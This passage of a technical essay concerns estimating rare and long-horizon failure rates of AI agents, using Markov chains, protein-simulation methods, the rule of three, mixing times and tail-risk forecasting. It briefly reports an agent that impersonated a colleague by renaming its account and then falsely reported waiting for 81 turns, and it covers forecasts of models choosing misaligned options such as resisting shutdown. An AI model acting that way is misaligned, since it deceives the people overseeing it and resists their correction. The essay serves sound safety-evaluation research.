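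*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared forecasts of this kind with the results of ten models. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8 percent of short tasks. Raising that rate to the fourth power predicts 33.0 percent success on tasks four times as long, but the model solved 22.2 percent. Average success across all ten models fell from 76.3 percent on short tasks to 50.5 percent on long ones, which is above the 34 percent that the same calculation predicts.

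Differences between tasks can make an agent do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, even if the agent does not become more reliable as it works. Suppose half the tasks have a failure rate of 10 percent per step and the other half 1 percent. The average rate among runs that have not yet failed starts at 5.5 percent and falls towards 1 percent, although the rate within each task stays constant.

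*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual curves of success against task length cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within a task, but that repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. If each task has its own constant failure rate, two attempts at a task both succeed exactly as often as one attempt at a task twice as long. If they both succeed as often as one attempt at a task less than twice as long, the failure rate rises on average during a task.

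Zhao applied this method to data from the evaluation group METR. For five leading models in the older of two releases, the matching length was less than double, which suggests a rising failure rate. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. The time a human needs may be only a loose measure of a task's difficulty, and the method assumes that a long task is just a longer version of a short one. If failure rates rise within tasks, forecasts from short runs will be too optimistic.

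### Lag time in molecular simulations

Chemists have been combining short runs into long forecasts for more than two decades. Proteins can take far longer to change shape than a single simulation lasts, so researchers run many short simulations from different starting shapes. They group the shapes into states and count the moves between them. The resulting Markov state model can estimate the speed of a slow change even if no single simulation shows the whole process, as long as the simulations together cover every part of it.

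Like coarse labels for agents, the grouped process is not Markov over short intervals (*Markov state models revisited*, 2026). Chemists therefore count moves over a longer interval, called the lag time. *Bridging Atomistic and Mesoscale Lithium Transport via Machine-Learned Force Fields* (2025) describes how lithium ions rattle in place. If the lag time is too short, this rattling dominates the counts and hides the slower movement from site to site.

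To choose a lag time τ, researchers calculate the implied timescale, −τ / ln λ(τ), where λ(τ) is the second eigenvalue of the table of moves counted over τ steps. In a true Markov chain, λ(τ) is the one-step eigenvalue raised to the power τ, so the implied timescale is the same at every lag time. If the states leave out some of the history that affects later moves, the implied timescale grows with the lag time and levels off only once the lag is long enough that the missing history no longer matters.

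The agent from the first section, which has a 1 percent chance of getting stuck at each step and a 4 percent chance of recovering once stuck, can illustrate this. Suppose the 4 percent is an average over two kinds of stuck agent that share a label. One kind has a 16 percent chance of recovering at each step, and the other has a 1 percent chance. Only one in five agents that get stuck is the slower kind, but that kind accounts for four in five stuck steps.

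| Lag in steps | Stuck agents that are stuck again after the lag | Forecast from one-step counts | Implied timescale in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 19 |
| 10 | 77% | 68% | 29 |
| 50 | 53% | 26% | 57 |
| 100 | 38% | 20% | 68 |

The true timescale is 84 steps. The one-step counts give the correct long-run share of 20 percent, but they imply that the influence of the starting state fades about four times faster than it does.

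Comparing the second and third columns is a Chapman–Kolmogorov test. If T(τ) is the table of transition probabilities over τ steps, a Markov chain must satisfy T(nτ) = T(τ)^n for every whole number n. *Exploring the free energy gain of phase separation via Markov State Modeling* (2017) explains that researchers need this test as well as the timescales because constant timescales show that the eigenvalues behave correctly, but the eigenvectors could still change with the lag time.

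A Markov model can satisfy the Chapman–Kolmogorov test more closely for some states than for others. *Selecting Features for Markov Modeling* (2023) examined the folding of a small protein, HP35. The implied timescales levelled off at lag times of about 10 nanoseconds. In a model built from the angles between the protein's atoms, the folded states passed the test perfectly, but the main unfolded states agreed with it only roughly.

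### What chemists still disagree about

Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, collect the separate views of more than ten developers of these methods without offering a consensus. Bowman uses the implied timescales mainly to discard very bad models, and considers comparison with laboratory measurements the real test. For agents, the equivalent would be to compare the chain's predictions with a few full-length runs not used to fit it.

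Giangreco and Caflisch warn that short simulations usually start from unrepresentative shapes. If the simulations end before the influence of those starting shapes fades, the fitted long-run distribution tends to resemble the sample, so the model only describes the data already collected. A tester who starts every agent in a clean state could make the same mistake.

Rare exits also remain slow to observe. Voelz gives the example of a protein that folds a million times per second when unfolded but unfolds only about 200 times per second when folded. Observing one unfolding therefore takes an average of 5 milliseconds of simulated time, which is very long for this field. The sticky agent's rare exits pose the same problem.

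Zuckerman argues that researchers can estimate some quantities without assuming the Markov property. To estimate the average time from a start to a failure, they can restart every failed run at the same starting point and wait for the process to settle. The average is then the total number of steps divided by the number of failures, whatever labels they use. This method needs data from after the process has settled, which short traces from a clean start do not provide.

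### A Chapman–Kolmogorov test for agents

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) tried such a test on language models in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, but used single reasoning traces, not agent runs. They treated each sentence of a model's reasoning as one step and used the model's internal activity to sort the sentences into a few hidden states. They squared the one-step table and compared it with the observed two-step table. In models trained to reason, the two tables usually matched more closely than they did for shuffled sequences. In a separate comparison, first-order memory also did better than second-order memory in most cases.

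Three things weaken this evidence. The procedure that assigned the hidden states assumed a first-order Markov chain, so it probably favoured sequences that look like one. Shuffled sequences are also a lenient standard, because independent draws satisfy the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation too, apart from sampling noise. Finally, a two-step test can miss errors that become large over longer runs. In the stuck-agent example, the two-step forecast would be wrong by only about 0.4 percentage points, but the 50-step forecast is wrong by 27.

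A test on agents could start with a few hundred runs of 200 steps. The researcher would fit a Markov chain to the first 50 steps of half the runs, then use it to predict the labels in the other half at steps 100 and 200. Comparing predicted and actual labels separately for each starting label would keep errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. The researcher would estimate margins of error by resampling whole runs, because neighbouring steps are not independent. If the implied timescales kept rising with the lag time, the labels would need more detail, such as how full the context window is or whether the notes contain a known error.

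Researchers already collect some of the necessary data. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) counted transitions in 347 recorded agent tasks. After executing an action, the agent executed another 68.0 percent of the time and checked its work 2.1 percent of the time. Counting transitions over 5, 10 and 20 steps would show how much the action labels leave out. They probably leave something out, since even in the conversations in *Old Habits Die Hard*, the answers two and three turns back had some influence.

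Passing the test would support forecasts only up to the length of the longest runs tested. An agent that passes at step 200 may still behave differently at step 5,000, when its context window has filled and its software has begun to replace old messages with summaries. Chemists who simulate proteins face less of this risk because the same physical laws apply throughout a simulation.

### States that short runs never reach

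A fitted chain gives no probability to a state that is absent from its data. Smoothing does not help, because it adds counts only for moves between states that the traces already contain. Suppose a tester records 50 runs of 20 steps by the sticky agent, which enters its bad state with probability 0.1 percent per step. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the runs enters the state. The chain would then forecast a long-run share of zero for the state, when the true share is 91 percent.

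Some states become possible only late in a run, for example after the context window has filled or a simulated business has run out of money. Short runs from a clean start will never contain these states, however many the tester collects. Chemists start new simulations in regions that earlier ones covered poorly, and a tester can similarly start runs from saved late-stage contexts. This works only for states that someone has already seen or thought of, so a few long runs are still necessary.

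States that appear only a few times are almost as risky. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents interacting in ten simulated worlds, included a state in its chain only after at least 20 visits. That is a sensible minimum for describing common moves, but if each visit to a state has a 1 percent chance of leading to disaster, there is an 82 percent chance that 20 visits will include no disasters.

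### Errors hidden behind normal-looking steps

A forecast can also fail when the traces contain every label but the labels don't show that a hidden variable is getting worse. Suppose agents that look normal start with an accurate picture of their situation. At each step, an accurate picture has a 1 percent chance of becoming wrong, and it then stays wrong. An agent with a wrong picture has a 5 percent chance of failing at each step, and other agents never fail. In runs of 20 steps, 6.7 percent of agents fail, or about 0.34 percent per step. A chain with the single label "normal" would use that rate to predict that half of all agents are still running after 200 steps, but only 17 percent are.

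Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, measured such a hidden variable directly. They built three simulated tasks, in which agents moved objects between rooms, found a way through locked doors, or called tools in the right order. The agent kept a structured record of its world, and they compared this record with the true state at every step. They counted the record as failed when its average agreement with the true state over a short window fell below one half.

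Near the difficulty level where success collapsed, the record failed before the agent's first invalid action in 71 to 78 percent of the failed runs. In most of the others, both happened at the same step. The median lead was two steps. The record was 79 to 88 percent accurate three steps before the first invalid action, but only 37 to 46 percent accurate by the time of that action. A chain that labelled steps only as valid or invalid would have missed this decline.

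These figures come from two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, and only from failed runs in which both events occurred. A forecaster would also need to know how often an agent with an inaccurate record recovers and how often it keeps choosing valid actions anyway, which these figures do not measure. In real tasks, the true state is often unknown, so it is much harder to include the record's accuracy in a label.

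The collapse is another reason to be cautious about extrapolation. In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time when it had to track 5 items and never when it had to track 20 or more. A finer search put the boundary at about 14 items, compared with 19 for GPT-4o mini and 10 for Llama-3 70B. If an agent has more to track as a long run continues, it may cross such a boundary, and transition probabilities from its early steps will no longer apply.

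The sudden drop in success is real, but it does not require a sudden change in how the model works, because small changes in the error rate compound over 40 steps. If the chance of a fatal error rises from 0.5 to 5 percent per step, success over 40 steps falls from 82 to 13 percent. The drop therefore does not safely rule out gradually accumulating errors, which Song and Cai argue would produce a smoother decline.

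Errors also stay hidden in less artificial runs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and locate the first error that led to each failure. The median error came 18 percent of the way through the run, and the visible failure followed after another 67 percent. A trace of the first 50 steps of a typical 100-step run would therefore contain the error but not the failure. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it.

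A label may reveal little about what an agent has done. In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An agent that had asked the right person would also be labeled "waiting".

### Drift measured in a simulation

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) reports that detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions across 847 workflows, with the middle half of cases falling between 52 and 114. Drift here means a fall in a stability index that combines 12 measures, such as how consistently the agents choose tools and how often they agree with one another.

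But Rath simulated the workflows without using any deployed agents. He modelled the agents on the characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and the simulation's parameters determined which outputs counted as correct. Assumptions about how agents behave therefore produced the median of 73, the fall in task success from 87.3 to 50.6 percent, and the finding that reminding agents of their early behaviour reduces drift by 70 percent. The paper's very small p-values mean that chance variation within the simulation is an unlikely explanation for these differences, but they are not evidence that the assumptions are true.

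TraceToChain's validation also used artificial traces, but to check whether the method could find an answer its developers already knew. In *Agent Drift*, the drift rate of real agents is unknown, and a simulation can estimate it only if someone has first measured the underlying rates in recorded runs.

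## How many runs, and how long, a direct test needs

The most direct way to measure a failure rate is to run the agent many times and count the failures. How many runs this takes depends mainly on how rare the failure is. If a failure lasts for many steps, the length of the runs and the state they start in also matter.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has probability p of deleting important data during a run. The chance that n independent runs contain no deletion is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no deletions can exclude, with 95 percent confidence, every value of p that would make that result less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

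Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, credit it to papers from 1981 and 1983 and describe it as very accurate when the number of trials is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had treated more than 30 patients. With fewer trials, the rule's upper limit is too high. After five clean runs, for example, it is 60 percent, compared with 45 percent from the exact formula.

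After 300 clean runs, the deletion rate could still be 1 percent per run. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 clean runs. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 3,000 is well below that threshold, but it has a 63 percent chance of at least one deletion in 3,000 runs and would then fail the test. The tester could decide beforehand to allow one deletion. This raises the upper limit on the deletion rate after n runs from 3/n to 4.7/n, so the test needs about 4,700 runs. The same agent would pass this longer test 53 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the shorter one.

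### Two precedents

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, so a tester would wait 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

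Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. In one program studied, the failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. An agent's developers face a smaller version of this problem whenever they change the prompt or retrain the model after a failure, because the clean runs they collected before the change came from a different agent.

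Redundancy, such as adding a separate monitor, doesn't avoid the testing either. If an agent fails once in 1,000 runs and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, we can multiply the two rates to get one undetected failure in a million runs only if the monitor is no worse at catching this agent's failures than at catching others. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot establish such independence at very low failure rates, because this would take as much testing as measuring the combined rate directly.

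They did find one favourable case, in which the expected test time falls to 16 days because the system receives only one input a month and a tester can check an input in a tenth of a second. Some agent tests save time in the same way, since a simulation can skip the days an agent spends waiting for a delivery or a reply, but the model still has to compute every step.

Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent requires observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years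 for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to test for them.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has now almost driven the first of these distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, so these figures do not give a separate death rate. Even with no deaths, the distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. Most of the evidence also came from carrying passengers in cities where the decision to deploy had already been made.

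*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except the miles it has driven. It argues that nobody would build a car without taking precautions, so it makes more sense to calculate how much the driving adds to people's existing confidence in the car.

Taking prior confidence into account can make a moderate test more useful. Suppose a developer is 90 percent sure that an agent never deletes important data, and thinks that otherwise it does so once in 1,000 runs. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean runs cannot exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000, but they should raise the developer's confidence from 90 to 96 percent. Most of that confidence still comes from the original 90 percent, which is a poor guide to a month-long deployment if the developer based it on 20-step tests.

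### Why a million steps can be worth 550

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Separate runs can be independent, but neighbouring steps of one run usually aren't. An agent that is stuck now will probably still be stuck at the next step, so the second observation adds little to the first.

In a two-state chain that has settled, the correlation between the states at two moments k steps apart is λ^k, where λ is the second eigenvalue. If π is the true share of time in one state, the share measured over a long run of n steps has a variance of about

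[π(1 − π)/n] × (1 + λ)/(1 − λ).

The part in square brackets is the variance for n independent observations. The remaining factor is the sum 1 + 2(λ + λ² + λ³ + …), which adds each step's correlations with the steps before and after it. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

For the sticky agent, with its entry rate of 0.001 and exit rate of 0.0001, the factor is 1,817, so a million steps are equivalent to about 550 independent observations. They estimate the long-run share of 91 percent with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. A tester who treated the steps as independent would report 0.03 points, which is 43 times too small. For the agent that gets stuck with probability 1 percent and recovers with probability 4 percent, the factor is 39, and a million steps are equivalent to about 25,600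 independent observations.

*Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar rule of thumb, which is to wait about one mixing time for each new observation that behaves as if it were independent of the last. The sticky agent's mixing time is about 1,170 steps, so a million steps give roughly 850 such observations.

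Both calculations need a good estimate of how quickly the correlation between steps decays, and coarse labels can make that estimate wrong. In the earlier example, where two kinds of stuck agent share a label, one-step counts give λ = 0.95 and therefore a factor of 39, but the slower kind raises the true factor to 129. A tester relying on the one-step counts would treat a million steps as equivalent to 25,600 independent observations, when they are equivalent to about 7,750.

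It is safer to make several independent long runs, measure the share in each, and calculate the standard error from the spread between runs. This requires no estimate of λ, but it does not correct a bias common to all the runs, such as the bias from starting in the normal state and stopping before they have settled.

### Short runs, long runs and seeded runs

The 10,000 short episodes described earlier contain about 200 entries into the bad state but almost no exits, so they only narrow the sticky agent's long-run share of time in that state to between 39 and 100 percent.

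A tester could instead start 200 runs of 500 steps inside the bad state. These use half as many steps and should produce about ten exits, which would be compatible with exit rates from about 0.00005 to 0.00019 per step. Combined with the entry rate, this narrows the long-run share to between 84 and 95 percent.

The table compares four ways to use 200,000 steps. The last column gives a rough 95 percent interval for the long-run share, assuming the counts are close to their expected values.

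| Plan | Longest run | Expected entries | Expected exits | Interval for the long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 normal starts of 20 steps | 20 | 198 | 0.2 | 39–100% |
| 20 normal starts of 10,000 steps | 10,000 | 35 | 17 | 85–95% |
| One normal start of 200,000 steps | 200,000 | 19 | 18 | 84–95% |
| 5,000 normal starts of 20 steps and 200 seeded starts of 500 steps | 500 | 101 | 10 | 84–95% |

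The long runs do as well as the seeded ones here because this agent spends most of a long run in the bad state anyway. Seeding still saves time, though not steps, because the tester can do all the short runs at once instead of waiting for a long run to finish.

Seeding also saves steps if the bad state is harder to enter. Suppose the entry rate is one in a million and the exit rate is unchanged, so the long-run share is 1 percent. Twenty runs of 10,000 steps would then have an 82 percent chance of containing no entries. In that case, the tester would know that the entry rate is below 1.5 in 100,000 but nothing about the exit rate, so the long-run share could still be close to 100 percent. With the mixed plan, 100,000 steps without an entry and ten exits from seeded runs would limit the share to at most about 35 percent. More steps from normal starts would lower that limit further.

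The relative error in the ratio of the two rates depends on 1/entries + 1/exits. For a fixed budget, this sum is smallest when the steps spent in each state are inversely proportional to the square root of the rate of leaving it. The sticky agent leaves its normal state at ten times the rate it leaves its bad one, so the best split is about 3.2 steps in the bad state for each step in the normal state. This would narrow the interval by only about one percentage point compared with an even split, so a tester who does not yet know the rates can divide the budget equally with little loss of precision.

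If an operator plans to restart the agent every 100 steps, most of the steps in the test budget should instead come from normal starts, because occupancy over such a short horizon depends almost entirely on the entry rate.

The few long runs needed to find unforeseen bad states can also supply starting points for seeded runs. The tester can save the agent's context, files and memory whenever a long run enters a suspicious state, and then start many shorter runs from these saved points. The saved points should come from several long runs, unlike in the pressured trading experiments, which used a single drifted record.

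The saved points from which test runs start should come from different times in a long run. Butler and Finelli considered software whose failure probability changes during a mission. To test it, engineers would have to put the system into a state typical of each moment of interest and measure the failure rate there. For an agent, this might mean starting from points saved at steps 100, 1,000 and 10,000. If the exit rate falls from each point to the next, a single rate will not predict a long deployment.

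### Estimating the mixing time from one run

These plans assume that the tester knows which states matter. Another approach is to watch one long run and estimate the mixing time, which is how long the chain takes to become nearly independent of its starting state. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gave the first method for calculating a confidence interval for the mixing time from one run alone, without knowing the transition probabilities in advance.

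Their guarantee holds for a finite chain that can get from every state to every other, is aperiodic and satisfies detailed balance. The 2017 paper proved that the run then needs a length of roughly

1/(π⋆ × γ⋆ × ε²),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here π⋆ is the long-run share of the rarest state, ε is the relative error that the tester will accept, and γ⋆ is the gap between 1 and the absolute value of the second eigenvalue. The mixing time is roughly 1/γ⋆, again apart from a logarithmic factor.

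For the sticky agent, the rarest state is the normal one, with a share of 9.1 percent, and γ⋆ is 0.0011. The product of that share and γ⋆ is 0.0001, exactly the exit rate. The formula therefore gives 10,000 steps, the average length of one stay in the bad state, before accounting for precision. Allowing an error of 20 percent multiplies this by 25, to 250,000 steps, and the logarithmic factors increase it further.

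The rarest state matters because a chain can behave very differently after reaching it. Hsu and colleagues prove this with two chains that both move from state 1 to state 2 with a small probability, say 0.001. State 2 leads back to state 1 almost every time in one chain, but only half the time in the other. The chains have different eigenvalue gaps, 1 and about 0.5, but they are identical until a run reaches state 2. A run of 250 steps that begins in state 1 has a 78 percent chance of never reaching state 2, in which case no analysis can tell the chains apart. If state 2 were as hard to leave as the bad state in the earlier example, the tester would miss a much larger difference.

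A run has to visit every state, which takes longer when there are many. Hsu and colleagues show that for some chains with d states, no method is reliable with fewer than about d × log(d)/γ⋆ steps, even if all the states are almost equally common. A language model has far too many complete contexts for a run to visit them all, so a tester has to group them under coarse labels. The guarantee then holds only if the labelled process is still a Markov chain.

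The 2017 paper also describes how to estimate a very small gap efficiently. If the chain barely changes from one step to the next, a slight error in the estimated eigenvalue can change the estimated mixing time several-fold. The method therefore uses every second step, then every fourth, every eighth and so on, until the estimated gap exceeds 0.31, and then converts the result back to single steps. This resembles the chemists' use of longer lag times, but its purpose is to reduce statistical error, not to correct for missing history.

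To decide when to stop, a tester needs an error margin that does not depend on the unknown mixing time. Hsu and colleagues obtain one by estimating each state's transition probabilities separately. In a Markov chain, the accuracy of the estimates for a state depends only on how often the run has visited it. The tester can recalculate the margin each time the run doubles in length, with a small correction for checking repeatedly, and stop when it is small enough. The margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the run's length, so halving it takes about four times as many steps.

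Detailed balance is a strong condition for agents, since some of their moves may be irreversible. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains*, extended the method to chains that don't satisfy it. The eigenvalues of such a chain can be misleading about how fast it mixes, so they used the pseudo-spectral gap instead. This quantity compares the chain with its time reversal over different numbers of steps and takes the fastest rate per step at which the influence of the starting state fades.

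Wolfer and Kontorovich later proved, in *Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible Markov Chains* (2022), that a run of about 1/(π⋆ × γ) steps is enough to estimate this gap, γ, to within a constant factor, which matches the result for chains with detailed balance. For high precision, their bound is much larger, at 1/(π⋆ × γ³ × ε²). The chain must still be able to return to every state, so neither version covers an agent that can shut down permanently or whose memory only grows.

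Hsu and colleagues note that the task becomes much easier if an experimenter can reset the chain to any state and sample the next step from there. An agent's developer can often do this exactly, by restoring a saved copy of the context, files and simulated environment, whereas a protein chemist can do it only approximately. Developers who can reset an agent this way therefore have a good reason not to rely on a single run.

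### Mixing times in larger environments

A run that is long enough in a small test environment may be too short in a larger one. *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) studies families of environments that grow by adding tasks or by making each task larger. It proves that, under its conditions, the mixing time of the best policy grows at least as fast as some positive power of the number of states. The mixing time therefore cannot stay fixed as the environment grows, but the theorem does not give the power, which could be small.

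The reason is that an agent's behaviour stops depending on where it started only after it has moved between regions. This takes longer when the agent stays in each region for a long time or when there are many regions. For example, an office agent might handle invoices one month and customer complaints the next, so we could learn little about its average behaviour over the year from the first month alone.

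Riemer and colleagues measured how many steps it took for the average reward of already trained programs to come within a chosen margin of its long-run value. The programs played up to seven Atari video games, switching to another game, chosen at random, after a fixed number of steps. The number of steps needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of games and to the time spent on each.

In a common research set-up, an agent plays six games, switching after 50 million steps on each. Riemer and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from their measurements, that the average reward would take about 5 billion steps to come within 10 percent of its long-run value and 15 billion to come within 5 percent. These estimates are for reward averaged over starting states, so they do not show how long any particular kind of misconduct would last. The experimenters also set the switching times themselves.

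A tester who can choose the agent's tasks does not have to wait for it to cycle through them. If invoices make up 70 percent of the work and complaints 30 percent, the tester can measure occupancy separately for each and average the results using those weights. This gives the right answer if the agent starts each task afresh. If it carries notes from one task to the next, the test also needs runs that switch between tasks, since a bad state that begins during invoice work may continue into the complaints.

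### What the steps cost in money and days

In the original vending-machine simulation, 2,000 messages took five to ten hours, or 9 to 18 seconds each. At 10 seconds per step, a run of 200,000 steps takes 23 days, and a million-step run takes 116 days. Using more computers does not shorten either run, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

The price of a step depends on the model and on how much text it reads. The table assumes a price of $1 per million tokens read and ignores the cost of writing. At that price, a step early in a run, with 10,000 tokens in the context window, costs one cent, and a step with 100,000 tokens costs ten cents. For the sticky agent's four plans, the table uses one cent per step for the 20-step runs and ten cents per step for all other runs, and it assumes that up to 100 copies of the agent can run at once.

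| Plan | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 normal starts of 20 steps | $2,000 | 6 hours |
| 20 normal starts of 10,000 steps | $20,000 | 28 hours |
| One normal start of 200,000 steps | $20,000 | 23 days |
| 5,000 normal starts of 20 steps and 200 seeded starts of 500 steps | $11,000 | 6 hours |

All the costs change in proportion to the price. Caching the unchanged part of the context can make rereading it cheaper, which would help the long and seeded runs most. Real tools or people may cost far more than the model, and tests that use them cannot skip the waiting time.

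Direct testing soon becomes too expensive as failures get rarer. Showing that an agent fails less than once per million steps takes 3 million steps without a failure. At one cent each, these would cost $30,000 and take 100 copies of the agent three and a half days. A limit of one failure per billion steps would raise this to $30 million and nine and a half years. Importance sampling, which the next section explains, can reduce the cost and time by making failures more common in the test and correcting for this afterwards.

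### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester completes 1,000 independent runs of 500 steps, all from a normal start, and finds no failures. The table gives the highest values consistent with this result at 95 percent confidence.

| Quantity | Highest value left open |
|---|---|
| Share of such runs that contain a failure | 0.3% |
| Failure rate per step, if it is constant | 6 per million |
| Chance of a failure in a 100,000-step deployment at that constant rate | 45% |
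| Share of runs that contain a failure, if the checker misses half of them | 0.6% |
| Share of runs that contain a failure, for a task type that makes up 1% of the test | 26% |
| Chance of a failure that only becomes possible after step 500 | 100% |
| Long-run share of time spent in the failed state | 100% |

The 0.3 percent limit applies to new runs of the same agent, with the same length and mix of tasks. A company that makes 10,000 such runs a day could still see 30 failures a day. The limit is much weaker for a task type with only ten test runs, and a malicious user can choose the task on which the agent does worst.

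The per-step limit also requires that failure be equally likely at every step. A tester can check this assumption within the 500 steps only if some failures occur, and a clean test has none. More 500-step runs would lower the first five limits, but lowering the last two requires longer runs or seeded starts.

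## Estimating rare behaviour with fewer samples

When failures are rare, almost all the runs in a direct test contain none. Several statistical methods get similar information from fewer samples. Researchers have measured reductions in sample size of about twofold to several hundredfold on single answers from language models. Each method adds an assumption, and some of these are much harder to satisfy when a run lasts for thousands of steps.

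### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A model that answers a query safely once may answer it harmfully on another try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A test with one answer per query records only whether that answer was harmful, so it can't show which of the safely answered queries had higher elicitation probabilities. In a large deployment, much of the risk often comes from the few queries for which this probability is highest.

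The method forecasts how high the largest elicitation probabilities will be among more queries than anyone has tested. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the largest values of the score −ln(−ln p), where p is a query's elicitation probability, follow one of these, the Gumbel pattern. The score of p(n) then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to larger n.

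On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log₁₀ p(n) by the same factor. For example, if the line for an invented evaluation of 1,000 queries puts p(100) at 1 in a million and p(1,000) at 1 in 10,000, −log₁₀ p(n) falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds.

| Number of queries, n | −log₁₀ p(n) | Forecast for the riskiest query, p(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
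| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

If the model answers 100,000 such queries once each, the same line implies a 12 percent chance of at least one harmful answer. Answering each of the 1,000 evaluation queries once would have had only about a 0.02 percent chance of producing a harmful answer. But the forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If p(1,000) had been ten times lower, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.03 percent, and if it had been ten times higher, 18 percent.

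Jones and colleagues tested the method on machine-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 queries for each. They measured the probability that a model would write one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation and no sampling. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Since 72 percent of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value, a minority must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

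A fixed sentence is a narrow definition of harm. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. The error was small partly because 100 samples cannot measure probabilities far below 1 percent, which leaves less room for large errors.

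They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned option, such as resisting shutdown, in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no evaluation prompt had made the misaligned option more likely than not.

For agents, a tester could replace the query with a starting situation, and the elicitation probability with the chance that a run from there contains the behaviour. The tester could then forecast the behaviour over more runs of the same length, but not over longer runs, which can reach new states. Doing 100 runs of 500 steps from each of 1,000 starting situations would take 50 million steps and cost $5 million at the ten cents per step assumed earlier for longer runs.

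### Sampling from an altered model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure each elicitation probability with fewer samples. It first shows that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. The researchers sent models 313 harmful requests, without the special wording people use to get past safeguards. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per request, 74.0 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

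A request counts towards the 74 percent even if only one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so the figure depends heavily on the accuracy of the model that judged the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would seem to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge makes fewer errors than this. If the judge's false alarms were equally common for every model, they could account for at most 17.9 percent of the requests.

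To estimate these small probabilities, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from a proposal model, an altered version of the real model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the real model gives answer x, let q(x) be the proposal's probability of giving it, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The real model's chance of a harmful answer is

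P = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

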